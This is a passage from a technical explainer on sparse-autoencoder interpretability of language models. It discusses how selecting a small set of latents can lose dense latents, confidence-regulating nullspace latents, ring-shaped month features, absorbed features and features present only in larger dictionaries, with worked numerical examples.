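The problem arises partly because the labels come from one set of prompts. On new names, none of the ten most selective latents was the most active. Instead, one latent was most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. A set chosen on the original 16 names would have missed these more general latents.

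A label can also stay accurate while the latent's role changes. When Munigety reworded the prompts as "After … arrived at the …, it was Tom who handed a … to", the name latents were almost as active as before, but ablating one lowered the preference for its name by only 0.42 logits, compared with 0.89 on the original prompts in the same experiment. This is one study of a small model with an SAE trained on very repetitive text, so the numbers may not hold in other settings.

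### Dense latents

Researchers often discard dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens) because it is hard to see what those tokens have in common. Some regard dense latents as a by-product of SAE training and have added penalties to remove them.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the span of its dense latents, removed that span from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the span of an equal number of other latents, the new SAE had many. Dense latents therefore seem to come from something in the model's activations, not from an accident of one training run.

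They identified several types in Gemma 2 2B:

| Type | What it tracks | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Before layer 10 for sentences and paragraphs, throughout for the text |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as opposed to words like "the" | Early layers |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the current passage | Middle layers |
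| Nullspace | In some cases, how confident the prediction is | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next word | Last layer |

A model needs information about its position in the sentence at every token, so it makes sense for a latent that tracks position to be active much of the time. But Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

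A reconstruction criterion would probably keep many dense latents, since a latent active on 30% of tokens has high variance for the size of its activations. Dense latents are left out when researchers filter candidates by frequency before selecting, or drop the dense ones afterwards because nobody can describe them.

Context-binding latents are especially prone to this because their meaning changes from one text to another. A pair of them seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified such latents while the model was writing and asked another language model which of the two topics the result resembled. The judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other passages. The usual way to label a latent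 is to collect its strongest activations from many texts and look for a common theme. That method would find no common theme here, even if the latent has a clear role in each text.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs one latent for each side of a signal that can be positive or negative. A selection algorithm that keeps only one of them loses half the signal. Suppose the signal is spread evenly between −1 and 1. With the SAE's own coefficients, one latent explains 50% of its variance. Refitting a linear decoder with a constant can raise this to 80%, because the decoder can then output a negative value when the latent is inactive. That value is the same for every negative signal, whether it is −0.1 or −0.9.

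### Latents and neurons that regulate confidence

The nullspace latents act through the model's final step. To predict the next word, the model normalises the last residual stream vector, rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every word. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no direct effect on these scores. But adding to the vector in those directions makes it longer, so normalisation shrinks its components in all other directions. This moves the scores closer together and makes the prediction less confident.

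For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, normalisation scales it to length 1, and the unembedding matrix uses only the first coordinate. Word A gets a score of 4 times that coordinate, and word B always gets 0. With a stream of (3, 0), the normalised vector is (1, 0) and word A has a probability of 98.2%. With (3, 4), the normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the probability falls to 91.7%. The second coordinate has no direct effect on the scores, but it changes the model's confidence through normalisation.

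Stolfo and colleagues described neurons that regulate confidence in this way in an earlier paper. To look for SAE latents with the same role, Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder direction lies in the ten directions that the unembedding matrix uses least. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents passed their threshold of 0.2. Three quarters of those were dense, and these dense latents made up 40% of all the dense latents in that SAE.

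They then removed the information along some of these latents' directions and compared the effect with that of 50 random latents. Some nullspace latents changed the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) much more than the random ones did, and one had a particularly large effect. When they held the normalisation factor fixed, the effect became much smaller, which supports the proposed mechanism. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so a latent's direction alone doesn't show that it regulates confidence.

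This loss comes mainly from the choice of selection criterion. If we weight errors by the unembedding matrix and ignore the normalisation, removing these latents appears to add almost no error. Checking only whether the top word stays the same would also miss the change, because word A is the top word in both cases of the example. KL divergence does detect the change: it is 0.064 when we drop the second coordinate from (3, 4).

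Selecting by plain reconstruction error may be less likely to drop these latents, because the ignored directions contain a substantial part of the residual stream's length. But it could still drop an MLP neuron that writes into those directions with large outgoing weights if the neuron's activation varies little. Someone who labels latents by the words they promote would probably also dismiss nullspace latents, because the words these appear to promote are mostly meaningless fragments that the model rarely saw in training.

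### Features with several dimensions

Some features don't fit on a single line. In Mistral 7B, the activations for month names form a ring in calendar order. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) report in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that moving an activation around this ring changes which month the model predicts, so the model appears to use the whole ring.

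A flat ring lies in a plane, so two perpendicular directions are enough to reconstruct it if we can use both at once. If an SAE uses only one latent per input for this feature, it needs many more directions. A single direction reconstructs a point on a ring of radius $t$ to within $\varepsilon$ only if the angle between the direction and the point is at most $\arcsin(\varepsilon/t)$. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 16 directions if their coefficients can be negative, and 32 if they can't. Keeping it within 1% takes about ten times as many.

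Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature fills part of a $d$-dimensional space and at most $k < d$ directions can be active for it at once, the number of directions the dictionary needs is at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For the ring, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, so the number grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, as in the example. Once $k$ reaches $d$, just $d$ directions are enough.

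An SAE may split the feature even when it can use both directions at once. Reconstructing a point at distance 1 from the centre, halfway between the two directions, takes an activation of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total. A latent that points straight at it needs an activation of only 1. A penalty on the sum of the activations therefore favours adding latents between existing ones. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a direction lowers the penalised error when the penalty isn't too strong. Their proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

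In an SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B, researchers found 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The twelve that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the total activation of these 77. A few of these latents would represent a few parts of the year, but they would not show that December is next to January, because that relation depends on how all the latents are arranged.

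This loss starts in the dictionary, and selection makes it worse. Each fragment explains little variance because it is active on few tokens, so an algorithm can drop most of them with little increase in reconstruction error. Neurons or other columns that are not sparse could behave very differently. For example, if two neurons encoded the ring's two coordinates, keeping both would preserve every month.

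As a remedy, Dalili and Mahdavi propose an SAE whose units are small groups of directions, so that one group can represent a whole plane. In Mistral, a single group contained the complete ring. Two of the eight groups that responded to months supplied 67% of the eight groups' combined strength, although a group naturally covers more than a single latent because it has more directions. On GPT-2, with matched budgets, a few of the new coordinates identified members of concept families more accurately, but the reconstruction was worse.

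### Feature absorption

Absorption makes a latent that looks easy to interpret fail to activate on some inputs that fit its interpretation. In the earlier example, a latent for words that begin with L is inactive on "lion" because that word has its own latent. This happens because the SAE is trained to activate few latents at once.

Suppose the model represents "begins with L" by a direction $p$ and the remaining meaning of "lion" by a perpendicular direction $c$, both of length 1. On "lion", the activation is $p + c$. Separate latents for $p$ and $c$ would each need an activation of 1 to reconstruct it, while a single latent pointing along $p + c$ would need an activation of 1.41. The single latent reduces both the number of active latents and the sum of their activations, so a limit on the first or a penalty on the second favours it. With the combined latent, the one for L is no longer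 needed on "lion".

If we keep the L latent and drop the one for "lion", the reconstruction loses the fact that "lion" begins with L, along with everything else about the word. If "lion" is rare, the share explained hardly changes. The researcher is unlikely to notice the gap, because the L latent's strongest activations all come from words that do begin with L. To find it, the researcher has to go through a list of words beginning with L and look for those on which the latent is inactive.

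The gap comes from the dictionary, but selecting a small set of latents can turn it into lost information, and the general latent's label doesn't reveal it. If the set includes both the general latent and the one for the exception, a new linear decoder can still recover the general property from a weighted sum of their activations. But a common property may have hundreds of exceptions, each with its own latent, and a small set can't include them all. Dalili and Mahdavi report less absorption in both GPT-2 and Mistral when they use groups of directions. This may be because one group can represent both a general property and the differences between the cases that share it.

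### Features that only a larger dictionary contains

A selection algorithm can only choose from the latents it is given, and a small dictionary has no latent for many features. Earlier work at Anthropic on groups such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods found that how often a feature occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it. A small dictionary therefore lacks many rare features before selection begins.

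Engels and colleagues also summarise work by Bussmann, Leask and colleagues that compared SAEs of different sizes. The additional latents in the larger SAEs either represented features missing from the smaller SAE or were more specific versions of latents it already had.

We can tell whether a latent from a larger SAE captures a missing feature or is a more specific version of an existing latent by inserting it into the smaller SAE, which is called stitching. Suppose the activation is (1, 0.5) and the smaller SAE reconstructs it as (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. A latent for a missing feature might contribute (0, 0.5), which reduces the error to zero. A more specific version of an existing latent might contribute (1, 0.1), which changes the reconstruction to (2, 0.1) and raises the error to 1.16 because the reconstruction now includes the same feature twice.

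A dictionary can contain both a broad alphabet latent and a more specific version of it. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found one latent for next words that begin with "C", active on 14% of tokens, and another for next words that begin with "cu", active on 0.6%. A small set chosen for reconstruction is more likely to keep the first. How much that matters depends on whether the model uses the narrower distinction, which reconstruction error doesn't measure.

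The missing features are lost because the dictionary doesn't contain them. When a feature is split into specific versions, selection can cause the loss instead, because a larger dictionary may divide a general feature among so many latents that a small set covers only part of it. Selecting from several dictionaries of different sizes at once would provide both general and specific latents. We would then have to refit the decoder, because the original coefficients would count some features twice, as in the stitching example.
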